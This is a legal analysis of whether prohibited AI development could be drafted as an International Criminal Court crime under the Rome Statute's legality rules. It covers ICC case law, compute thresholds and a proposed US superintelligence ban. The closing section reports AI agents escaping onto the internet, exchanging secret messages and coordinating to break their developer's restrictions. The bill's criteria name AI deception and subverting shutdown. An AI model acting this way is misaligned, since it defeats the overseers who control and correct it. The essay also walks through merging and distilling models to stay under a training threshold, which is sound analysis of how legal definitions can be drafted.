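# Defining Prohibited AI Development as an International Crime: Legality, Technical Lists and Gravity

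## Article 22 and the task of defining an AI crime

The International Criminal Court, in The Hague, tries individuals for crimes listed in the Rome Statute, the treaty that states adopted on 17 July 1998 to create the court. The consolidated text (International Criminal Court, 2021) lists four crimes: genocide (Article 6), crimes against humanity (Article 7), war crimes (Article 8) and aggression (Article 8 bis), roughly the launching of an unlawful war by a state's leaders. In the preamble, the member states call these "the most serious crimes of concern to the international community".

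Developing an AI system is not one of the four crimes in the Rome Statute, however dangerous the system. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group of people. A crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, a war crime requires an armed conflict, and aggression requires a state's use of force. Building an AI model does not in itself meet any of these requirements. AI developers can still come before the Court because of what other people do with their products. *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, considers whether companies that supply AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes. The natural legal basis is Article 25, which covers anyone who purposely helps someone commit a crime, including by providing the means. But a supplier can be liable on this basis only if someone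 commits, or at least attempts, a war crime.

No state appears to have proposed a crime that would close this gap. Amendments go through the Assembly of States Parties, where the Statute's member states vote. The Assembly's *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) lists pending proposals from seven states and describes none as being about AI. Five date from 2017 or earlier. Of the two recent ones, Sierra Leone's concerns slavery and the slave trade, and Vanuatu's would add ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, as a fifth crime. When the Assembly met in special session in July 2025, the amendment before it concerned the Court's jurisdiction over aggression. The environment still dominated the debate in November 2026, when *Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026) reviewed the ecocide proposal and a newer plan to list environmental destruction as a crime against humanity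 in a separate treaty.

The idea of an AI crime comes from private authors instead. *Article IX*, part of a model treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a one-sentence note inviting states to explore extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately sets out to build superintelligence. The note misdates the Rome Statute by ten years. Pearce (2025), in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, considered the Court in much more depth as a model for enforcing a treaty that limits AI development. He wanted treaty drafters to study how the Court divides work with national courts and obtains cooperation from states. He thought it politically improbable that an international criminal court would be given jurisdiction over dangerous AI development, and noted that many people would find the Court's four existing crimes far more heinous than a developer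 overstepping a limit.

The question here is whether states, if they wanted such a crime, could draft a definition that judges could apply under the Statute's own rules.

### The text of Article 22

Article 22 is headed *nullum crimen sine lege*, Latin for "no crime without law". This is the principle of legality, under which nobody may be punished for conduct unless a sufficiently clear law made it criminal at the time. The University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law* reproduces the short article in full.

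Paragraph 1 requires both that the conduct be a crime within the Court's jurisdiction and that it be one "at the time it takes place".

Paragraph 2 sets out the rule of strict construction. Judges must read the definition of a crime narrowly, may not extend it "by analogy", and must resolve any ambiguity in favour of "the person being investigated, prosecuted or convicted". The protection therefore starts with the investigation, before any charge. The Court has had to settle in its rulings how strict the rule is in practice.

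Under paragraph 3, Article 22 does not affect whether conduct is "criminal under international law independently of this Statute". Suppose fifty states ratified a separate treaty that made it a crime to build superintelligence and required each of them to prosecute offenders at home. Article 22 would not prevent this, and any of the fifty could imprison an engineer. The Court in The Hague could still not convict the engineer, because paragraph 1 requires a crime within its own jurisdiction and paragraph 3 does not add any. The planned convention on crimes against humanity that Mehta discusses would work the same way, by requiring states themselves to prevent and prosecute those crimes.

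Articles 24, 25 and 30 also limit what a drafter can do. Under Article 24, nobody is criminally responsible for conduct before the Statute entered into force, and if the law changes before final judgment, the version more favourable to the accused applies. Under Article 25, the Court can try only natural persons, so the defendant would have to be an executive, an engineer or an official. This is awkward for AI because, as Pearce pointed out, the actors that anyone would want to regulate are mostly corporations. Under Article 30, unless the Statute provides otherwise, the defendant must have acted with intent and knowledge, which includes awareness that a circumstance exists. If the crime were defined by a measured threshold, the prosecutor would ordinarily have to prove that the accused knew the system had crossed it.

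### What legality demands

Nearly everyone in international criminal law accepts the principle of legality, but its content is not settled. Corsi, in *An Argument for Strict Legality in International Criminal Law*, reports a count of 281 treaties that mention the principle, most of which don't specify what it involves. Her own version starts from the bare maxim and adds that the law must be prior, certain and strictly read, with a written code as a further goal. The criminal lawyer Kai Ambos, whom she cites, treats written law as a requirement of the Rome Statute from the start, which brings the requirements to four.

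Written law means that a crime must be set out in a text adopted as criminal law by those entitled to make it. If governments at a summit jointly declared that nobody should build superintelligence, and a laboratory built it the next year, the declaration would not make that an offence. A binding treaty might not either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of AI training and prohibit dangerous research. A state that ignored those limits would breach its obligations to the other parties, but breaking a prohibition is not necessarily a crime, and Corsi warns against turning prohibitions into crimes by interpretation. The requirement of written law protects the authority of the lawmakers. For the Court,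 those are the member states, acting through the Assembly, which the International Criminal Court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) describes as the Court's legislative body.

Under the requirement of prior law, conduct is criminal only if the crime was already in effect when the conduct took place. If a company finishes training a model in March, a new crime takes effect in June, and a test in July shows that the model is over the new threshold, the training was not a crime and cannot become one. Enactment alone is not enough for a crime to apply. Gabriel Hallevy, whose scheme Corsi borrows, separates the enactment of a criminal rule from its validation, which comes only once the authorities have published it widely enough to give notice. Entry into force may also come later than enactment. Whether the company may keep using the model after June depends on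 whether the drafters included use or possession in the offence.

Legal certainty requires wording precise enough for people to act on. If the offence were "developing dangerously powerful AI", a team building a tool that finds security flaws in a bank's software could not tell whether it was covered, since the same tool would help a thief. Corsi quotes the test that the European Court of Human Rights set in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), that people must be able to know from the wording, if need be with the help of the courts' interpretation of it, which acts will make them liable. She thinks the text should specify the mental state as well as the act. She also requires fair labelling, which means that the name of a crime should express the wrong that the offender did. This is a problem for the suggestion in *Article IX*, because a crime against humanity is an attack on civilians, and a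 person who trains a model has not yet attacked anyone.

Article 22 requires judges to read the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy, so they cannot fill gaps the drafters left. Suppose the crime covers only training a model with more than a certain amount of computation. A company could stay just below the limit, then get the performance it wanted by letting the finished model compute for much longer on each question. Even if a judge were convinced that the danger was the same, the judge would have to acquit.

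Law that is clear and in force before the conduct gives people fair warning, so they can avoid committing a crime or prepare a defence if they are prosecuted. Certainty and strict interpretation also limit prosecutors and judges, who could otherwise decide afterwards whom a vague crime covers. Corsi's main example of this problem comes from the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. They had jurisdiction over sexual violence in the 1990s, but international law had no definition of rape, as their own judges acknowledged. The judges supplied definitions that differed between chambers, and did so in final judgments, when it was too late for the accused to prepare a defence against them.

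If anything, the case for strict legality is stronger for AI than in the cases that Corsi wrote about. Many lawyers still think the tribunals were right, and their argument would come up again over AI. They argue that strict legality sometimes lets a guilty person go free on what looks like a technicality, and that treaty-makers cannot keep up with inventive wrongdoers. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar line in 1995, when it held that English judges could abolish a husband's immunity from a charge of rape without violating legality. Corsi disagrees with that judgment, but even someone who accepts it should hesitate to apply it to AI. People know that rape is wrong without being told by a treaty, whereas the computation that produces a prohibited model looks much like the computation that produces a permitted one, so an engineer has to rely entirely on the text for warning.

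### The AI terms a definition would need

A *training run* is a computation that sets or adjusts an AI model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Engineers measure its size in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), the number of individual arithmetic steps. FLOP here means the total for the whole run, although elsewhere the same letters often stand for operations per second. A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which a law prohibits or regulates a training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft uses compute thresholds to limit training and would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them.

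A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a system can do, for example whether it can break into computer networks or carry out AI research without human help. FLOP, by contrast, measure the amount of computation used to train a model.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. This working definition would not suffice for criminal law, and legal drafts differ on what should replace it. The question is now a practical one because lawmakers in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

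### The difficulty, and the drafter's choices

Making the definition of an AI system more precise tends to make it go out of date sooner. If states set a threshold in FLOP because models of that size worry them, engineers may later find ways to get the same ability from less computation, and equally worrying models would then fall below the threshold. A fixed test has a similar weakness because it covers only the abilities its writers thought to test. A more flexible definition, such as "any system posing a serious risk to humanity" or "any system that the competent body designates", does not go out of date in this way, but developers may be unable to tell before a training run whether the run would be a crime.

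States cannot realistically amend the Statute whenever the technology changes. The Assembly of States Parties added blinding laser weapons to the war crimes article in December 2017, and by November 2024 it counted 20 ratifications from a membership of well over a hundred. Aggression took longer. The 1998 Statute named the crime but did not define it, states agreed on a definition only in 2010, and the Court's jurisdiction over it began on 17 July 2018, exactly twenty years after the treaty was adopted. In July 2025 the Assembly noted that nobody had yet opened an investigation into the crime.

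Vanuatu's ecocide proposal gives an idea of the texts needed to add a crime. It contains a new entry for the list of crimes in Article 5, a new article defining ecocide, and draft Elements of Crimes, the document in which the Assembly sets out what a prosecutor must prove for each crime. The proposal defines ecocide by its likely harm, which would be harder to do for an AI crime. Ecocide requires knowledge that an act is likely to cause "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment", so the definition need not specify a technology. A crime of prohibited AI development would have to apply before any harm occurred, when the definition could describe only a system or a plan for one.

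Anyone drafting that description has to know first how the Court's judges would read it. The choices then come in this order:

1. Whether to describe the prohibited system in words, or to define it by a measure such as a compute threshold or a result on a capability evaluation.
2. Where to put the technical detail. It could go in a technical annex that forms part of the Statute, in the Elements of Crimes, or in a list that some other body keeps and the Statute merely points to, which lawyers call criminal law by reference.
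3. How to change that detail: who may do it, how much notice developers get, and what happens to a training run that is already under way.
4. Which violations are grave enough for an international court, and which to leave to national law.

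## How judges would read the definition under strict construction

Judges usually interpret a treaty in light of what its signatories wanted to achieve, but they usually interpret a criminal provision narrowly, so that nobody is imprisoned on a guess about what the lawmaker meant. The Rome Statute is both a treaty and a criminal code, and judges at the International Criminal Court disagree about how to combine these approaches.

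### The judges' method

The ICC (2014) judgment on Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader tried over an attack on the village of Bogoro, contains the fullest account of the method. To interpret the Statute, the judges started from the general rules for reading treaties in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under those rules, a judge gives each term its ordinary meaning, in its context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The Katanga judges stressed that this is a single exercise with no fixed order, so a judge may not ignore the purpose just because the ordinary meaning looks clear. If the meaning is still obscure, or the result is absurd, the judge may turn to other evidence of what the states intended, such as the records of the negotiations.

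Article 22 bars judges from extending a crime by analogy. The ICC judges wrote that they therefore could not apply a crime to situations "not expressly provided for in the actual wording". If a term is still ambiguous after they have interpreted it and checked the negotiating records, they must read it in favour of the accused, because in their view the drafter should not benefit from unclear wording.

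The distinction between interpretation and analogy matters a great deal for a new crime. A judge interprets by asking whether an act falls within an ordinary meaning of the words, and reasons by analogy by applying the words to an act they do not cover because it is just as harmful. Suppose it were a crime to train a model on more than 10,000 AI chips without a permit. Whether that includes chips rented in someone else's data centre is a question of interpretation, and a judge could well decide that it does. If a company did the same amount of computation on 9,000 faster chips, a conviction would need an analogy, so the judge would have to acquit. The distinction is harder to draw in real cases. Lawyers have argued for years over whether the Statute's ban on poisonous gases covers modern chemical weapons.

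### How much weight purpose should have

In 2012 the Court acquitted Mathieu Ngudjolo of taking part in the attack on Bogoro. In a separate opinion in his case, Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert wrote that Article 22 "overrides the conventional methods of treaty interpretation", above all the appeal to purpose, whenever judges decide on someone's criminal responsibility. She wrote that the drafters had wanted to keep the Court from the "judicial creativity" that people suspected in other courts. Schabas, in *Strict Construction and the Rome Statute*, calls her opinion the Court's most significant treatment of strict construction.

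The majority in Katanga disagreed with her. They answered that if judges applied the rule first, they would automatically have to read every provision in the accused's favor before honestly trying to work out what it meant.

Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji went furthest in the other direction. In 2016, in the case against William Ruto, then Kenya's deputy president, he wrote that strict construction does not take precedence over purpose and is "not the first port of call". He added that Article 22(2) is part of the Statute, so judges should read it in light of the Statute's purpose too. Schabas remarks that this made the rule a victim of the principle it contains.

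The Katanga majority took a middle position on the role of purpose in interpretation. They said that the aim of ending impunity could never justify a result incompatible with a literal reading of the text, but that judges must always take this aim into account. The two statements are consistent only if purpose helps a judge choose between meanings the words already have.

This is probably the best reading of Article 22, and the drafting history that Schabas traces gives it some support. At the start of the Rome Conference in June 1998, the proposed text also forbade judges to interpret a definition "as proscribing conduct not clearly criminal under it". Within days, a working group dropped those words and added the sentence on ambiguity. The dropped words would have supported Van den Wyngaert's view. The added sentence applies "in case of ambiguity", which seems to mean after judges have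 first tried to work out the definition's meaning.

Schabas thinks states adopted the rule of strict construction in reaction to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose judges had extended the law of war crimes to civil wars. On his account, states wanted to make sure judges never did such a thing again. If so, it is odd for a judge to set the rule aside by appealing to purpose.

Interpreting a crime by its purpose could change the verdict in many more cases about AI than about murder or pillage. If states declared that they had created the new crime to keep AI under human control, a judge who gave that aim great weight could bring almost any advanced system within a loosely worded definition. A judge who agreed with Van den Wyngaert would acquit in the same cases. Drafters can't know which judges will sit, so they need wording that would lead both kinds of judge to the same verdict.

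### Whether the rule changes outcomes

Judges have rarely decided a case on Article 22(2). Schabas notes that the 2015 edition of a leading commentary on the Statute cited no ruling of the Court on the paragraph, although the Court's judges constantly cite the Vienna Convention. *Mapping interpretation by the International Criminal Court*, an empirical study of how the judges argue, suggests from a small sample that the Court's flexible use of the Vienna method may be inconsistent with strict construction.

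The clearest exception is a 2009 decision about Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops were fighting in the Central African Republic. The pre-trial judges had to decide whether a commander who fails to control his troops is liable for crimes that his failure did not help cause. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had required no causal link. But the Statute makes a commander liable for crimes committed "as a result of" the failure, and the judges held that strict construction required them to give those words effect. This helped the defence little, because the judges also held that the failure need only have increased the risk of the crimes, and they sent Bemba to trial.

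Another part of the Bemba decision matters more for AI. Schabas reports that the judges again relied on strict construction in holding that the intent and knowledge required by Article 30 do not include recklessness. They also refused to try Bemba as a co-perpetrator for lack of evidence of intent, so the narrow reading probably did make a difference to him. On the same reading, if the head of a laboratory believed the next training run had a one-in-three chance of producing a prohibited capability and went ahead, they would lack the mental element of the crime, because knowing of a risk is not enough. To cover such a person, drafters would have to write a lower mental element into the crime.

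In other cases, judges faced an unclear term and did not use the rule. In 2010, pre-trial judges ruled on the Prosecutor's request to investigate the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election. They had to decide what kind of group counts as an organization whose policy can turn ordinary crimes into crimes against humanity. The majority conceded that the Statute was unclear on this point, which seems to be the situation states wrote the ambiguity rule for. But it assessed groups case by case, without "a rigid legal definition", and allowed the investigation. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented at length in favour of a much narrower meaning, and he did not mention Article 22(2) either.

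Schabas is most critical of the conviction of Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi in 2016. Al Mahdi had helped to destroy mausoleums in Timbuktu, Mali, and pleaded guilty to directing an attack against religious and historic buildings. The men who destroyed them used pickaxes and iron bars, and by Schabas's account the nearest enemy forces were hundreds of kilometres away. In the law of war, an attack normally means combat action. The Hague Regulations of 1907 have one article that protects cultural property during sieges and bombardments and another that protects it in territory an army already controls. Schabas argues that the drafters of the Statute deliberately copied only the article on sieges and bombardments. If he is right, the Court convicted Al Mahdi of an act that was wrong under international law but was not a crime under the Statute. The guilty plea makes the case a weak precedent, since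 neither side had much reason to dispute whether the destruction was an attack.

The case of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, tested a different kind of wording. His convictions included forced marriage, which prosecutors had charged under the clause on "other inhumane acts" at the end of Article 7's list of crimes against humanity. The clause covers acts that are similar in character to the listed crimes and that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury. In a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, the pre-trial judges acknowledged that the Statute does not mention forced marriage. They asked instead whether forcing women to serve as "conjugal partners" to Ongwen and his fighters met the terms of the clause.

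On appeal in *Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen*, the defence argued that forced marriage was not a crime in its own right under the Statute and that sexual slavery already covered it (Kenny, 2024). In December 2022 the Appeals Chamber rejected both arguments. It held that the clause was compatible with legality because it is limited to acts of similar character and gravity. It also found that forcing someone into a conjugal union causes harm that the listed crimes do not fully capture.

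The Ongwen judges did compare one act with another, but the states had written the comparison into the definition. The definition of an AI crime could do the same with wording such as "or any other system of similar capability", and the Court might well accept it. But that wording would give developers much less warning than the clause on inhumane acts gave Ongwen. Abducting a girl and giving her to a fighter as his wife obviously causes great suffering, whereas whether two AI systems have similar capability depends on which tests somebody runs.

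Kenny also describes a drafting technique that would be more useful for AI. The definition of forced pregnancy states that it does not affect national laws on pregnancy, and the appeal judges relied on this to dismiss an argument about Uganda's abortion laws. The definition of an AI crime could likewise state which activities it does not cover, such as running a finished model or testing one for safety.

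Overall, strict construction has had some effect on who is responsible for a crime and what they must have known, but very little on the definitions of the crimes themselves, even though Article 22(2) is about those definitions. One small exception came before any trial, in 2015, when the Prosecutor referred to strict construction in explaining why she would not take the situation in Honduras further.

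### What a developer must be able to foresee

Besides interpreting the definition, judges may ask whether the accused could have foreseen a prosecution. The test comes from *Kokkinakis v. Greece*, in which a Jehovah's Witness challenged his conviction for proselytism, a vaguely defined offence, before the European Court of Human Rights. The Court found that the conviction violated his freedom of religion, but held that the law was clear enough because Greek courts had published a settled line of rulings on its meaning.

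*Cantoni v. France* (1996) concerned a supermarket manager who sold products such as vitamin C and antiseptics. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicinal products, which it defined broadly. The European Court of Human Rights held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it. It expected special care from professionals, who are used to being cautious in their work. The court concluded that, with good advice, the manager would have known from earlier French rulings that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

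The ICC (2021) adopted a test of this kind in its appeal ruling on Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader accused of crimes in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. Sudan had not joined the Statute, so the case reached the Court through a referral by the United Nations Security Council. The defence argued that the Court could try him only for acts that were already crimes under Sudanese law or under international law that applied in Sudan. The pre-trial judges had thought it enough that the Statute was in force at the time.

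The Appeals Chamber held that this was a mistake. If the conduct takes place in a member state, or the accused is a citizen of one, the text of the Statute gives enough warning. Otherwise, judges must look at the criminal law that applied to the accused at the time and ask whether a reasonable person could have expected such charges. The law must also have been clear and accessible.

Abd-Al-Rahman lost anyway, because the ICC judges concluded that the risk of prosecution was foreseeable "to an officer of Mr Abd-Al-Rahman's rank". They pointed to his long military career, his command over militiamen and soldiers, and a March 2002 agreement in which Sudan's government and a rebel movement promised to protect civilians. They also gave great weight to the broad match between the Statute's crimes and customary law, the unwritten law that states accept as binding. Judge Ibáñez agreed with the result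 but thought her colleagues had confused the Court's jurisdiction with the rights of the accused.

The ruling still stands, and in a later ICC opinion one judge found that the defence had not met the threshold for reconsidering it. When the trial judges convicted Abd-Al-Rahman in October 2025, they applied the same test of foreseeability and accessibility. Völkerrechtsblog's *Echoes of Darfur* reports that they also relied on Sudanese law, including the Criminal Act of 1991.

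The Abd-Al-Rahman test would be a serious obstacle to prosecuting an AI crime. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have not joined the Statute. Both can veto a Security Council referral, so a referral of a case from either country is very unlikely. If the Council did refer one, the prosecutor could not rely on the Statute alone. Customary law helped in Darfur, but it would not help here because it does not make training an AI model a crime. The case would probably depend on whether the country had its own criminal ban at the time.

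Large AI developers employ lawyers, and under *Cantoni* this would count against them. A company that trains a model close to a legal limit could hardly object that it needed legal advice to understand the limit. But the supermarket manager's lawyer in that case could have looked up earlier rulings, and there would be none for a new AI crime. Lawyers also cannot tell a company what a model will be able to do before anyone has trained it. Since the Court tries only individuals, judges would have to ask what each defendant could have known. Abd-Al-Rahman's rank counted against him, so a chief executive who received the legal advice would be in a worse position than an engineer who never saw it.

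The duty of care can also conflict with Article 22(2). Suppose a company's lawyers advise that it is unclear whether the definition covers its plan, and the company goes ahead. On the reasoning in *Cantoni*, the company took a known risk. Under Article 22(2), the judges have to acquit if they cannot resolve the doubt either. The Court has to follow its own Statute, so the special care expected of professionals would help the prosecutor only where a careful lawyer could tell from the text whether the plan was covered.

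### Strict legality against judicial development

One argument for letting judges develop the law is that they cannot avoid it. *By Men, Not Gods* (Garibian, 2019) opens with a passage from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that no rule can be detailed enough to settle every case in advance, so somebody always has to choose whether the rule covers a new case. Garibian criticises the judges of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda for hiding this choice by claiming only to uncover a meaning that the lawmaker had already put into the text.

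Defenders of strict legality can accept that judges have to choose and still insist on limits. Garibian reports that the Yugoslavia tribunal stated such a limit in 2002, when it said that a court may clarify the elements of an existing crime, but may not define a crime that had no definition or punish an act that nobody had regarded as criminal. The tribunals' own definitions of rape, which Corsi criticises, are hard to reconcile with this limit. If the Statute prohibited "superintelligence" without defining it, judges who wrote a definition during the first trial would also exceed the limit.

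Others rely on the gravity of the wrong. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen argued after the Second World War that punishing those responsible mattered more than complying with the rule against retroactive law. Corsi replies that the evil of an act is not enough to give notice that it is an international crime. She doesn't think national criminal law gives such notice either, which conflicts with the reasoning in the 2025 Abd-Al-Rahman judgment. She also rejects the compromise of convicting the accused and reducing the sentence to make up for the lack of notice.

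A crime of prohibited AI development would be useful mainly as a deterrent, because no court would be left to punish anyone if superintelligence killed everyone. A rule cannot deter people who had no way of knowing it beforehand, so the risk of extinction does not strengthen Kelsen's argument for retroactive punishment.

A fast procedure for amending the technical detail would keep the definition up to date better than judicial interpretation would. The argument that treaty-makers cannot keep up is stronger for AI than for older crimes, because the technology changes so fast, but judges are hardly quicker. Abd-Al-Rahman committed his crimes in 2003 and 2004, and the trial judgment came more than twenty years later. If a court took even a quarter of that time to decide that an old definition covered a new technique, developers would already have moved on to other techniques.

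### Does "training" cover merging or distilling a model?

Suppose the Statute made it a crime to train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but did not define "train". A company that wants a model above the limit trains two models of the same design, each with a trillion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) each. By a common estimate, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so each run takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is lawful. The company then merges the models by taking a weighted average of their parameters. A parameter with the value *a* in one model and *b* in the other becomes *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*, where *w* is between 0 and 1. This takes three arithmetic steps per parameter, or about 3 × 10¹² FLOP.

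Engineers normally use "training" to mean that a model learns from data through many small adjustments. Merging uses no data and happens in one step. The context might confirm this narrow meaning, for instance if another provision referred to "training or modifying" a model. The law's purpose supports a broader meaning, because the merged model may be as capable as one that the law prohibits. A judge who took Van den Wyngaert's approach would acquit at once. Judges who followed the Katanga method would probably acquit too, since it is an argument by analogy to say that merging is as dangerous as training. The prosecutor would have the best chance with a judge who reasoned like Eboe-Osuji.

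Drafters could instead define training as any computation that sets or adjusts a model's parameters. Merging sets the parameters of a new model, so a judge could apply this definition without reasoning by analogy. The prosecutor would still lose, because the merge itself used about 30 trillion times less computation than the limit. The prosecutor could win only if the definition expressly included the computation that went into the two original models in the total.

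Distillation raises a different question, which is what computation to count. Engineers train a smaller "student" model to imitate answers produced by a large "teacher" model. This is training on any reading, because the student learns from data through many small adjustments. But "using more than 10²⁶ FLOP" could refer to the student's run alone or to all the computation behind it. If the teacher took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the student 2 × 10²⁵, the student's run is far below the limit, but the two together are above it.

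The phrase could arguably have either meaning, so a judge who chose the wider one would be interpreting the text and could properly consider its purpose. A conviction is therefore more likely for distillation than for merging, but judges still in doubt after considering the purpose and the negotiating records would have to acquit. Even on the wider meaning, the prosecutor would struggle to prove that the accused knew the total was above the limit if the teacher was another company's model and that company had never disclosed how much computation went into it.

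## Describing the prohibited AI system in words

A definition in general language avoids the problems with merging and distillation because it prohibits systems based on what they can do, regardless of how engineers made them. A bill now before the United States Congress is a good test of whether developers could tell in advance which systems such a definition covers.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

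The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) is one of the British and American bills that Perrigo reported. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It is not law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

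The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules. The sponsors used a number to define the pause, 10²⁵ training operations, but defined superintelligence in words. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system counts as superintelligence under the bill if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

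The definition was wider three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar issued with the announcement, covered any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second half of the definition covered the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

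These changes could decide a case. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI equal to human reasoning. A prosecutor could have quoted Brockman against OpenAI under the word "match", but his remark proves much less if a system has to beat humans in most domains. Neither Stan nor Fortune mentions the clause about easy modification in the introduced bill. An international definition should leave it out, because a developer cannot know what other people will find easy.

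The ban also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence but have what the bill calls precursor characteristics. The term means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill names six, according to a November 2026 article in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and using it only inside the company counts as deployment. Reason describes two of the six, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three others. The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, lists among the banned abilities. A court would have to settle some question about each of the other five.

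| Characteristic | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | Whether automating part of the work is enough, and how much acceleration is "great" |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | Whether it matters that the computers' owner gave permission |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | What to compare the help with: a textbook, a search engine or an older model |
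| Deceiving humans | Whether bluffing in a card game counts, or a false answer that served no goal |
| Modifying its own functions | Whether a system does this by saving notes that affect its later answers, or only by changing its parameters |

Individuals who violate the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors also want what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. The International Criminal Court could not impose that, but it could imprison an executive for up to 30 years, or for life in extreme cases.

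### What a developer could know in advance

The comparison with human performance does not specify which humans. A model may do better than the average adult in almost every school subject but worse than a specialist in each. "Most domains" also requires a list of domains. Suppose a company's model beats people on 60 of 100 tests, and 30 of those 60 are in mathematics. A court that counts mathematics as a single domain will reach a different total, and the company cannot know beforehand how the court will count.

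It is even harder to know whether a system could disempower humanity, because nobody can safely test this. A court would have to infer the answer from the system's lesser abilities and from expert witnesses, who would probably disagree. The sponsors presumably added the precursors because a laboratory can at least try to test for them.

The phrase "could lead to" requires a prediction. Better memory and the ability to write code could both lead to superintelligence, as could cheaper chips if a chip counted as a characteristic of a system. A judge can apply the six characteristics and ignore the phrase if the list is complete. But if they are only examples, a prosecutor could add a seventh, and the accused would first learn of it from the charges. If the text allowed both readings, ICC judges should treat the list as complete, because Article 22(2) resolves ambiguity in favor of the accused.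 Drafters would have to make the list expressly open for the phrase to have any effect, and the crime would then have no clear limit.

Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Its sponsors said when introducing it that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason accepts that people could debate whether this is "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

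The objection fairly reflects what the sponsors intended, but it is less clear how the International Criminal Court would interpret the same words. The bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, which could mean any part of the process or all of it, from choosing a question to judging the result. Every leading laboratory would be covered if automating any part were enough, but there may be none that has automated the whole process.

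Judge Van den Wyngaert, who wanted strict construction to override arguments from purpose, would presumably have chosen the narrower meaning. The Katanga majority would have considered the purpose of the ban and, if still unsure, the records of the negotiations. A statement like the sponsors' in those records would support the wider meaning. One panel might therefore convict an engineer whom another would acquit.

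Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Laboratories test their models for hacking and weapons knowledge because they know that a new model may be good at both, so a prosecutor could argue that almost any large training run is reckless. Under the Rome Statute's usual requirement of intent and knowledge, by contrast, engineers could hardly be guilty of developing a prohibited system, because they seldom know before a training run which abilities the model will have. They could be guilty of possessing or deploying it once their own tests had shown what it could do. With words like these, guilt would depend at least as much on the choice of verb and mental element as on the description of the system.

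An American developer unsure whether a plan is lawful would have an office to ask. Under the bill, Roll Call reports, companies would submit plans to the new department before development and obtain its approval before public deployment. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague. The International Criminal Court has no office that gives companies such advice. Its judges also have no clear power to strike a crime from the Statute, so they could only interpret a vague one narrowly.

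### The case for breadth

The sponsors base their case on what has already gone wrong. Sanders's Senate office describes an incident at OpenAI, made public in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own. They sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A list of specific banned abilities written a few years ago might well have missed this kind of coordination. A ban only on finished superintelligence could also come too late, because by then people might be unable to shut the system down.

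The office also points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or pause development if their technology gets ahead of their safeguards, and it presents the bill as holding them to this. The promises weaken one industry argument, because companies that considered such general words clear enough to guide their own decisions can't easily call them meaningless in a statute. But a company that makes such a promise decides for itself when the condition is met, and a criminal court cannot leave that decision to the accused. Casar makes a related point in Roll Call, saying that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

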